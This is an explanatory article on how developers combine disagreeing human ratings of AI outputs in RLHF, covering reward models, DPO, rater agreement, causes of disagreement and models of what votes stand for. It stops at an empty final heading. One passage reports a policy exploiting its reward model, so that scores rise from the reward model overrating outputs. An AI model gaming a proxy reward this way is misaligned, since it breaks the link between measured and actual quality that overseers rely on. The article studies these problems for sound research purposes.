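# Aggregating human ratings of AI outputs when majority and minority raters disagree

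## How human ratings become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' outputs. Developers apply it mainly to language models, the systems behind chat assistants. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and at that stage it tends to reproduce whatever the text contains, including harmful and biased passages. RLHF comes after this stage. Raters (called annotators or labellers in many papers) make pairwise comparisons, in which they read two outputs that answer the same prompt and pick the better one. Further training then makes outputs like the chosen ones more likely.

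Raters often disagree, and a developer then has to decide whether to follow the majority. Three raters out of five may prefer an answer because the other two missed an error in the alternative, or because the three share a misconception. On a question of taste or morals, there may be no mistake on either side. The decision depends on which of these is the case. It also depends on how training turns votes into numbers, because information about the disagreement can be lost at any step of that process.

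### Collecting and combining the votes

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) divides the procedure into four steps. First, raters rank outputs. Second, where several raters judged the same output, the developer aggregates their judgements. Third, the developer uses the result to train a reward model, which gives any output a numerical score. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards outputs that score higher.

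MultiPref, a public dataset of comparisons, contains a prompt that asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is the better gift. One answer discusses factors such as style in 356 words, while the other takes 53 words and leaves the choice to personal preference. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) use the two answers as an example of a contested pair, which is a pair of outputs that raters disagree about. Here the disagreement is over length. Suppose five raters judge the two answers and three prefer the short one.

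The simplest way to combine the five votes is to store only the winning answer, as a majority label. The label is the same whether the vote was 3–2 or 5–0. Zhang and colleagues describe this as standard practice in training reward models, and *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) objects to treating close and unanimous votes equally. The developer could instead store the share of raters who chose each answer, here 60% and 40%, as a soft label.

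Two early projects collected votes in very different ways. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine outputs at a time. A ranking of four yields six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine yields 36, all from one person. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers chat with a model and choose between two replies at each turn. Workers picked the reply they wanted to continue with or, when the task was to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. The interface also recorded how strong each preference was. The team discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, regardless of strength.

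### Fitting the reward model

A reward model needs a rule that connects its scores to the raters' choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance that a rater prefers output A to output B, given a prompt *x*, depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

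Here *r* is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of three points gives 95%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities.

Training searches for scores that make the recorded choices probable. For a pair with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

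$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the dataset. If the model scores the short necklace answer one point above the long one, a recorded win for the short answer costs 0.31 and a recorded win for the long one costs 1.31. Each record pushes the two scores apart in the winner's favour, with a force equal to the probability that the model had given to the opposite result: 0.27 for the expected win and 0.73 for the upset. The force shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero. A pair stored as a clean win therefore goes on widening the gap, however close the vote was.

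Strong reward models are still trained this way. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight of them with the Bradley–Terry loss alone, on 26 million pairs, each with one chosen and one rejected response. Their best model outscored every other open reward model they tested on seven benchmarks. Human raters and language models shared the labelling.

### Optimising the policy

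The last step changes the language model itself. In this role it goes by the name of policy: a probability distribution over the outputs that it might give to a prompt. The policy produces an output, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of outputs with high scores. Ouyang and colleagues maximised an objective whose core is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

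where π is the policy in training and π₀ is its starting point, a model that had already learned to imitate answers written by the contractors. The second term is a penalty for moving away from that starting point. If training raises the probability of the short necklace answer from 1% to 10%, the logarithm of the ratio is about 2.3, and with β at an illustrative 0.1 the change costs 0.23 points of reward. The reward model has to score the answer at least that much higher to make the move worthwhile. The average of the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, hence the name KL penalty.

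The penalty exists because a reward model is a stand-in for the raters and is most reliable on outputs like those they compared. A policy optimised far enough against the reward model will find outputs that the model overrates. Bai and colleagues observed this when they split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised policies against the first model and scored the results with the second. The two models gave similar average scores up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first gave higher average scores than the second, so part of the apparent improvement came from the first model overrating the policies' outputs.

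Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model. Its starting point is a piece of algebra. For any given reward function, the policy that maximises the penalised objective multiplies each output's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Turned round, the same equation expresses the reward of an output as β times its log ratio, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so the log ratios can take the place of the scores in the Bradley–Terry loss:

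$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

DPO fits the policy to the recorded winners and losers in one stage, and β still controls how far the policy may move from the reference model. Like reward model training, DPO needs a winner and a loser for each pair, so a 3–2 vote stored as a win is treated the same as a 5–0 vote.

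### How often raters agree

In the InstructGPT project, the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group, without a screening test, to check whether the results carried over. That group agreed 77.3% of the time, so careful selection alone does not explain the level of agreement. Bai and colleagues found only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. They had chosen not to filter workers by agreement, hoping that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for it.

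Chance inflates these percentages, because two people who choose between two answers by tossing a coin agree half the time. Statisticians correct for this with coefficients such as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If each option gets about half the votes, 72.6% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.45, and 63% to 0.26.

Agreement in later projects has stayed in this range. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of instruction following, used 16 raters who had each judged at least nine of ten easy pairs correctly, and collected four votes per pair. On average, a rater matched the others 67.0% of the time, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across task categories. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 online workers rated 900 responses individually, with about five workers per response. The agreement coefficient between one worker and the average of the others was 0.320.

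Part of the variation comes from the question raters answer. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports 69.00% agreement when crowdworkers judged helpfulness alone, 66.53% when they judged safety alone, and 61.65% when they gave one overall preference. An overall preference leaves each worker to decide how to weigh safety against helpfulness. Coyne makes a related complaint about InstructGPT, whose raters had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". He argues that a rater could take that to mean company policy, community standards or a personal view, and suggests that such vagueness partly explains low agreement across the field.

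Better instructions can raise agreement between raters a good deal. In *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) paid experts $250 an hour to judge answers to questions about images, with three experts on each item. In pilot rounds, some experts marked answers down over details they could not determine from the image, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The team rewrote the instructions to focus on major errors and omissions, and the share of items that all three experts judged the same way, as correct or incorrect, rose from 61% to 75%. This corresponds to a rise in pairwise agreement from 74% to 83%, since one of the three pairs of raters still agrees when the vote is 2–1.

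Ties make agreement rates harder to compare. When one rater prefers the short answer and another calls the two equal, a strict count records a disagreement, a lenient count records none, and a count that drops ties leaves the comparison out. Yasunaga and colleagues report a rate of "non-disagreement", which rose from 0.63 to 0.75 under the new instructions. They then excluded from the benchmark any comparison on which the three experts gave three different verdicts or the majority called a tie. The choice of tie rule matters because ties are common. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that they make up 26.32% of the votes in MultiPref after very long texts are removed. An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without its tie rule and instructions, and a five-point gap between two projects may reflect nothing about the raters.

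### One vote per pair, or several

An agreement rate is also an average, and very different patterns of opinion can produce it. Two raters will agree 72.6% of the time if everyone is unanimous on 45% of pairs and opinion is evenly divided on the rest, leaving more than half the pairs without a majority. They will agree equally often if every pair has a clear majority, with 84% of people favouring the same answer. Distinguishing between these patterns requires repeated votes on the same pair.

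Many datasets have only one vote per item. Ouyang and colleagues say that most of their comparisons were labelled by just one contractor each, because of cost. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people from many countries, each conversation has one participant, so no two people rate the same item, as *Whose Gold?* (2026) points out. For realistic training data, the *ResponseRank* experiments used MultiPref but kept only one randomly chosen vote of the four on each comparison.

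Disagreement in such a dataset is invisible on any one pair, but it still affects the reward model. Suppose the data contain 100 prompts much like the necklace question, each with a short and a long answer and a single vote, and the short answer wins 60 times. If the reward model treats the 100 pairs as alike, training raises the short answer's score relative to the long one's on 60 pairs and lowers it on 40. These updates balance when the model gives the short answer a 60% chance of winning, which is a score gap of 0.41. The gap reflects the disagreement between people because it shows up as a split across similar pairs. (With many options, this averaging leads under some conditions to the ranking of a Borda count, which orders options by their average share of votes.) How well the averaging works depends on which pairs the model treats as similar. It also loses how each person voted, so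 60 people who always want brevity and 40 who never do produce the same gap as 100 people who each want it 60% of the time.

In their work on InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models trained on some raters' votes predict the votes of others. They divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's votes 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. That is close to the rate at which raters agreed with one another.

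Research on split votes relies heavily on two datasets that keep several judgements per pair. One of them, MultiPref, contains 10,461 pairs of responses from six language models to 5,323 prompts. Two crowdworkers and two experts with graduate degrees in the relevant field judged each pair on a five-point scale that allowed ties, and 227 people took part in all. According to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), raters judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately and then gave an overall preference. With an even number of votes, there may be no majority. When Huang and colleagues counted the helpfulness votes with equal weight, 12.27% of pairs were tied.

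HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs of responses, each rated by three to five people. Each rater scored both responses for helpfulness from 1 to 5 instead of comparing them directly. Researchers infer a preference from the difference between the scores, counting one point as slight and two or more as significant. The original release contained only aggregated scores and left out the samples with the most disagreement. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual ratings with the creators' help and published them. Their release does not identify the raters, so researchers cannot follow one person's judgements across pairs, which MultiPref allows.

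Zhang and colleagues used the individual votes to count the pairs on which raters preferred different responses, excluding those where nobody had more than a slight preference. The remaining disagreements made up 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. On 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, each response had at least one rater who thought it significantly better. Agreement was low in both datasets, with a kappa, weighted to penalise large differences more than small ones, of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The gap between the datasets is weak evidence about their raters, because MultiPref's raters compared responses while HelpSteer2's scored them one at a time.

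Disagreement on this scale can also disappear from summary results. *Whose Gold?* compared labels from different pools of raters and found that the winner changed with the pool for 29.8% of items, while the ranking of the language models being tested stayed the same. A ranking averages over thousands of items, so reversals in opposite directions cancel out, but a reward model trains on the individual items. For the necklace question, where raters favored the short answer 3–2, the developer can record a full win for that answer, record a 60% share, call it a tie or discard the pair, and each choice gives the reward model different training data.

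## Why raters disagree and what their votes stand for

How a developer should record a 3–2 vote depends on why the raters split. Some may have made a mistake. One prompt in HelpSteer2 asks for an algorithm that finds a generator of a group of integers, and one answer proposes the sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. A rater who doesn't know the mathematics could easily prefer it. In other cases the prompt is ambiguous. Asked to "pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program), one model describes itself as a robust server, while another prints a command prompt and waits for input. Both follow a reasonable reading of the request.

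Two answers can also be acceptable when the question is clear. An answer can date Malaysia's independence to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" divides raters by taste. A request for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet divides them by values, because one answer lists methods and the other rejects the practice. Some raters have no settled opinion and choose an answer only because the task requires a choice.

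### How common each cause is

Zhang and colleagues estimated how often these causes occur by reading contested pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and working out what had divided the raters. They developed ten categories from 100 randomly chosen pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each to see whether they assigned the same causes. Their agreement was moderate (kappa 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2). A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

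| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying versus refusing | 5% | 4% |
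| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements and broken output | 14% | 24% |

Length, which split raters over the necklace answers, is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Factors such as length, complexity and underspecified prompts influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences and that developers are wrong to treat dissenting votes as noise.

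The figures for errors may be too low, because if the researchers missed the same mistake as some of the raters, they would have attributed the split to style or some other visible difference. Identifying an error also doesn't fully explain a split, since two raters can both notice a small mistake and differ over how much it matters. The shares also depend on the prompts. Disputes over refusals are much more common in MultiPref, probably because it includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, many of which people wrote to provoke bad behaviour.

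If most splits come from taste, a reward model should give contested pairs smaller score gaps than pairs on which raters agree. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training reward models on each dataset and measuring the gaps on 500 held-out pairs. For a model trained to predict the combined 1-to-5 ratings in HelpSteer2, the average gap was 1.57 points on pairs where no rater opposed the majority and 1.22 on contested pairs. The gap rose to 1.34, closer to the figure for agreement, on pairs where raters had strong preferences in opposite directions. Even pairs that most raters called a tie had an average gap of 0.86.

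They also tested whether a small gap could warn that a pair is contested. They measured how often a method ranks a random contested pair as more divisive than a random agreed one, so guessing scores 0.5. On MultiPref, a Bradley–Terry model scored 0.458 when trained on majority labels and 0.438 when trained on every individual vote. A model that predicts both an average score and a spread of scores for each answer reached 0.615, and it predicted which answer raters preferred just as accurately. The best result on HelpSteer2 was 0.648, from a model that predicts how many raters would give each rating from 1 to 5. A developer who relied on these last two models to find contested pairs would still miss many.

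Language models that act as judges have a similar weakness. On MultiPref, a model with a widely used judging prompt picked a winner for 73.8% of the pairs that raters disagreed on and 73.1% of the pairs they agreed on. When raters were split between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A developer whose model refuses whenever some users would want a refusal will therefore do badly on such an evaluation, even though people disagree about that policy.

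### Votes with no settled opinion behind them

All of these methods assume that a vote expresses a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many votes do not. They draw on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. An answer may also be a constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations the wording brings to mind, or a measurement artefact, which comes from confusion about the task or inattention. A genuine preference stays much the same over time and when the question is reworded.

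In PRISM, some people scored the same exchange more than once on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. One rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same reply, in which a model answered "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help. They classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view.

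Those proportions come from cases selected for inconsistency, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are among votes in general. The classification also depends heavily on content. A large swing on a greeting counts as a non-attitude because there is little in a greeting to have a preference about. A swing from 87 to 54 on a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model counts as a constructed preference, because a rater could see the reply as balanced or evasive.

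A second dataset gives a better idea of how many ratings depend on wording. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people to score the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100, with most prompts chosen because they were borderline. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of these prompts that make the same request in different words. The same person's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of 281 comparisons, and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. This evidence is narrow because it comes from only three pairs, which a single researcher judged to be equivalent.

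Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated how inconsistent raters affect small panels. For each of the 150 prompts, they repeatedly drew five raters and recorded whether a majority considered the prompt harmful, with 50 points as the threshold. They drew from all the raters, then from the more consistent half, then from the less consistent half. Compared with the full pool, the majority verdict changed on 17 prompts (11%) with the more consistent half and on 11 prompts (7%) with the less consistent half. The abstract gives 18.6% as the share of verdicts that flip when inconsistent raters are filtered out, but this figure appears to add the two counts together.

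Filtering also shifted the verdicts toward harm. The consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so a developer who kept only those raters would train a more restrictive system. It is unclear whether that system would be better, because the measure of consistency is flawed. It compares how much a person's scores vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random selections of prompts. A careful rater who distinguishes mild requests from severe ones on the same theme can therefore look inconsistent. Keeping a random half of the raters would also flip some close verdicts, but the simulation has no random half for comparison. It provides good evidence that close verdicts depend on who is in the pool, but little reason to think the consistent raters are right.

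### Raters who would accept both answers

A pairwise comparison doesn't show whether a rater would also have accepted the losing answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead asked 20 people in Malaysia to mark each answer as acceptable or not and write a short reason. The study used 107 prompts about locally contentious matters, such as language policy and religion, with three answers to each. Three people judged the answers to each prompt.

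On 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each approved by two or more raters. One of these prompts was about expressing solidarity with Gaza at work. All three raters accepted an answer that gave pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. If a developer keeps only the answer with the most support, the other is recorded as the losing answer in the training data, even though most of the raters accepted it.

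A general readiness to accept answers could by itself produce the 79% figure. Raters accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If each acceptance were an independent event with that probability, at least two of three raters would accept a given answer 72% of the time, and at least two of the three answers would get that majority on 80% of prompts. The instructions may have encouraged this readiness by telling participants that there was no single correct answer and that they could accept all three. The written reasons are better evidence, because they show people approving different answers for different and sensible purposes.

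The results from Chua and colleagues are relevant to the format of the question. A rater who likes both necklace answers but slightly prefers the short one casts the same vote as a rater who finds the long one useless. Chua and colleagues do not claim to measure opinion in Malaysia, and 20 people would be too few to do so.

### What a small panel can reveal

Even when every rater has a firm opinion and reports it accurately, chance decides who is on the panel. Suppose that 60% of a population prefers one answer and 40% the other. For a randomly chosen panel with an odd number of members *n*, the probability that the minority's choice wins is

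$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, 0.4^{k}\, 0.6^{\,n-k}$$

If the population splits 60–40, a panel of three raters returns the minority's choice when two or three of them belong to the 40%. The probability is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³, or 35%. It falls only to 32% with five raters, 15% with 25, and 2% with about 100. Small panels do better when opinion is less evenly divided. If the population splits 80–20, a panel of three returns the minority's choice 10% of the time and a panel of five 6%.

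Three votes are equally weak evidence of how divided people are. An evenly split population produces a unanimous panel of three a quarter of the time, so a 3–0 vote doesn't establish a consensus. A 2–1 vote for answer A has a probability of 43% if 60% of people prefer A and 29% if only 40% do, so it favours A being the majority's choice by odds of just 3 to 2. The panel may also leave out the people who would object. A group that makes up a fifth of the population has no member on 51% of panels of three and 33% of panels of five.

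The count also doesn't show why people voted as they did. A 2–1 vote could come from two people who like brevity and one who doesn't, from two who missed an error and one who caught it, or from three who had no opinion. More votes on the same pair would give a better estimate of how opinion divides, but they would not show which of these explanations is correct.

### Telling the causes apart

Asking the same people again shows whether their opinions are stable. If 60 people in 100 always prefer the short necklace answer and 40 always prefer the long one, everyone will give the same answer twice. If instead each of the 100 has a 60% chance of picking the short answer each time, a person's two answers will match 52% of the time.

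Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between so that raters don't answer from memory. In their example, repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. Developers can also reword a prompt or swap the order in which the two answers appear. These checks don't detect when raters interpret a question differently but consistently. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both would pass every repeat test.

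Separate ratings for each criterion can reveal this kind of misunderstanding. If two raters agree that an answer is informative but cold, and disagree only about whether it is helpful overall, they differ over what "helpful" means or how much warmth matters. Raters in *Safe RLHF* agreed more on separate questions, which suggests that some disagreement is of this sort. If clearer instructions raise agreement, as they did for Multimodal RewardBench, part of the earlier disagreement was about the task.

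Written reasons help to find errors, because a rater who writes "the second answer gets the date wrong" has made a claim that an expert can check. If the expert confirms it, the developer can treat the opposing votes as mistakes, at least about accuracy. If raters cite tone or length, the expert has no factual claim to check. Reasons are less reliable as evidence of why a rater preferred an answer, because someone who forms a preference on the spot can form a justification for it at the same time.

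A split along group lines suggests that raters have different values or experiences, though the pattern can be weak. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm scores, while men and more educated or liberal participants gave lower ones. Yet personal traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits, while features of the prompts explained 27.3%. The prompts ranged from benign to clearly harmful, which created variation that differences between people could not explain. Personal traits can therefore explain little of the overall variation even if groups disagree strongly on particular prompts.

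When raters disagree along group lines, they may differ partly over facts as well as values. For example, people who have suffered online abuse may know more about its effects. Detecting a group pattern takes a fair number of raters from each group, so it can't be inferred from three votes on a single pair of outputs.

### Extension, evidence and authority

Even when a developer knows why raters split, what to do about it depends on why the developer asked for their votes. For example, repeated ratings and written reasons might establish that the five necklace raters had stable tastes and made no mistakes, but that alone wouldn't settle whether three votes should beat two.

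Coyne distinguishes three roles that a rater's vote can play. First, it may extend the designers' own judgement to cases they have no time to decide. Raters should then answer as the designers would, and designers can overrule a vote they think is wrong. Second, a vote may be evidence, in which case what the rater knows or reports gives the designers a reason to believe something they didn't already know. Third, a vote may carry authority because of who the rater is. The raters then have some right to decide how the system behaves, and the designers have a reason to comply even if the raters haven't persuaded them.

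Coyne also separates evidence about facts from evidence about a community's beliefs or preferences. The correct dose of a medication doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, but whether an expression is offensive depends on a community's standards. A rater with an unusual view of what is offensive is not mistaken in the way that someone who misreads a dose is, and that view is part of what the developer is trying to measure. This distinction affects every stage of handling votes.

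| What a vote is | Whom to choose | How to check them | How to count votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers' judgement | People likely to judge as the designers would | Test answers written by the designers; agreement between raters | A single winner is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Agreement between raters | A single winner is usually enough |
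| Evidence about a community's preferences | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Neither test answers from the designers nor agreement | The share of votes for each answer |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Neither test answers from the designers nor agreement | Depends on what would be fair |

The InstructGPT project is an example of extension. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own judgements as a soft cut-off when hiring raters. Under the extension model, even a 5–0 vote can be wrong if all five raters misunderstood what the designers wanted. Coyne thinks Anthropic's early work fits the evidence model better, because Anthropic let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

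Checks that suit factual questions can distort the results of an opinion survey. In a community that divides 60–40, two people chosen at random agree only 52% of the time, so a developer who finds 80% agreement on such a question has probably recruited people who are too similar. Dismissing raters who often dissent makes this worse by removing the minority from the estimate. For factual questions, recording only the majority answer is defensible because, by the jury theorem, a majority is more reliable than any one of its members under certain conditions. The theorem doesn't justify reducing a 60–40 division of opinion to a single winner, because the developer wants to know the division itself.

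Authority is the most demanding role. A lone contractor has no authority, but Coyne suggests that a group acquires it when its members form a representative sample and the organisation agrees to be bound by what they decide. He compares such a group to a "mini-legislature". Majority rule is the usual default for settling disagreements among its members, though he thinks fairness may call for giving some groups extra weight.

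One objection is that raters can't have authority over a company that designs their task, pays them and can dismiss them. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies with power over those same governments. This shows that an organisation can give up some control, but the comparison applies only to a company that actually does. A company that discards results it dislikes has kept its authority. Coyne warns that companies may cite their raters' expertise or representativeness to appear less responsible for harm while still making the important decisions themselves.

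The models imply different responses to the 3–2 split on the necklace question. If the vote extends the designers' judgement, the split means that the guidance on length was unclear, and the designers should decide. If the vote is evidence about what users like, the best estimate is that 60% prefer the short answer, with a standard error of 22 percentage points. If the raters have authority and follow majority rule, the short answer wins, but five contractors are hardly representative. If the developer wants evidence about which answer is factually better, the vote is of little use, because the raters disagree about length.

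Coyne would choose between the models according to the question. He would treat votes on whether a medication dose is correct as evidence about facts, and votes on whether an expression is offensive as evidence about a community. He favours extension for questions of tone, because they have no correct answer and a company has a legitimate interest in the style of its own product. He favours authority where reasonable people persistently disagree and the decision affects the public.

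Some combinations of the models are self-defeating. A developer cannot select raters for agreement with the company and then claim that they speak for the public, because that claim depends on the raters' independence. Votes can more easily serve as both evidence and authority. For example, a jury's verdict has force both because jurors tend to find the truth and because the court chose them at random.

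### When an answer is accurate and offensive

Many outputs raise both factual and value questions, so they can't simply be divided between experts and the public to judge. Suppose a user asks for the exact words of a song lyric containing a slur, and the system quotes the line correctly. Anyone with the lyrics can check the quotation. Whether the line offends people is also an empirical question, but the answer is the share of the population that takes offence. Neither the lyrics nor a survey of who takes offence can settle whether the system should quote the line anyway.

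The division between facts and values applies to the questions an output raises, and one output can raise both kinds. Who won the 2020 US presidential election is a question of fact, but Coyne treats the choice between answering and refusing to engage as one for representative raters, because a refusal raises questions of democratic legitimacy. Harm can also involve both kinds of question. If harmfulness is partly a matter of fact, the people exposed to a harm may be better placed than others to foresee it. The developer then needs raters with a range of experience, which is a different aim from matching the make-up of the population.

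An overall preference combines the answers to all these questions in one vote, so the result can conflict with the raters' judgements on the individual questions. Suppose three raters consider an answer acceptable only if it is both accurate and harmless.

| | Accurate? | Harmless? | Acceptable overall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
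| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Suppose three raters each accept an answer only if it is both accurate and harmless. One thinks it is inaccurate, another thinks it is harmful, and the third finds neither fault. Each rater is consistent, yet two of the three call the answer accurate, two call it harmless, and two reject it. The answer passes if the developer asks about accuracy and harmlessness separately and combines the majorities, but it fails if the developer asks only for an overall verdict. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox, because courts face the same choice when judges vote on the separate elements of a case.

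With the separate votes, the developer can ask an expert to check the claim that Rater 3 considers false. If the claim is true, Rater 3's objection disappears and a majority would accept the answer overall. A fact check can't resolve Rater 2's objection if it comes from a different standard of what is harmful. The overall votes alone would show two rejections, but not that one of them rested on a mistake.

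### Rating dimensions separately

Coyne proposes a separate rating process for each dimension. Experts could judge accuracy, a representative sample could report what offends them, and people trained in the company's style could judge tone. Each group would have its own instructions, checks and way of counting votes. Changing only the rule for combining votes wouldn't be enough, because unsuitable raters may already have answered the wrong question. Separate processes require more labour and computing, but Coyne cites earlier experiments in which ratings of individual aspects worked better than overall ones.

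The developer still has to turn several judgements into one decision about what the system should do. Suppose 90% of raters judge answer A more accurate than answer B, while 60% judge B less offensive than A. Bradley–Terry models trained separately on the two questions would score A 2.20 points higher for accuracy and B 0.41 points higher for avoiding offence. If the developer adds the scores with equal weight, A clearly wins. B wins only if the developer gives offensiveness more than 5.4 times the weight of accuracy.

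The sizes of these gaps depend on how many raters agreed, and are a poor measure of how much each difference matters. Nine in ten raters might notice that B gets a date wrong by a year, which might be a trivial error, while the 60% who find A more offensive might consider it deeply insulting. A simple sum would still favour A, because near-unanimous votes produce large gaps. Weighting the dimensions equally therefore gives the most influence to those on which raters agree most.

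Coyne acknowledges that his proposal doesn't settle the weights, but points out that every system trained on a single reward already contains such a weighting, whether or not anyone chose it. He also suggests asking the original question about the weights. The designers could set them using their own judgement, look for evidence of what weighting a community would prefer, or let a representative panel decide. Panel members may disagree about the weights just as they disagreed about the answers. They may also want different weights for different prompts, since an error of one milligram can matter a great deal in an answer about medication, while an error of one year in a joke about a historical figure may not matter at all.

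## Checkable facts and when the majority is probably right

A split vote is easiest to interpret when one of the two answers is correct and the raters are trying to find it. The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, describes how often a majority succeeds at this. It assumes that a group chooses between two options by majority vote, and that each member independently picks the correct one with the same probability *p*, known as competence. If *p* is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows.

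For an odd number *n* of raters, the probability that the majority is right is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^{k} (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If five raters are each independently right 70% of the time, exactly three of them are right 31% of the time, four 36% and all five 17%, so the majority is right 84% of the time. With 25 such raters, the majority is right 98% of the time. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, the majority of five is right 32% of the time, and larger panels do worse.

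Adding two raters makes the majority more likely to be right only if each rater's probability of being right, *p*, is above one half. The new votes can change the result only if the existing majority leads by a single vote. They then correct a wrong majority if both are right, or overturn a right one if both are wrong. The probabilities of these two outcomes are in the ratio *p* to 1 − *p*, so the extra votes do more harm than good when *p* is below one half.

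*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the assumptions of Condorcet's original jury theorem: equal competence, better-than-chance reliability, independence, and a choice of exactly one of two options. A comparison of AI outputs can violate the last assumption because both answers may be wrong, or both right, as with the two dates for Malaysia's independence. The developer then has to make the question more precise before a majority can be right about it.

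The assumption that raters do better than chance also needs evidence. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) treats each independent voter's competence as unknown and finds that the theorem's conclusion almost never holds if nothing favours competence over incompetence. This result has little bearing on raters who have passed a relevant test, but it means that using a large panel is no substitute for testing them.

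Equal competence matters less in large groups than in small ones. If raters are independent and their competence varies but averages above one half, the majority of a very large group is still almost certain to be right. In a small panel, weaker raters can outvote a stronger one. If an expert who is right 90% of the time joins two raters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time, so the developer would do better to ask the expert alone or give the expert's vote more weight.

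### How much a particular vote proves

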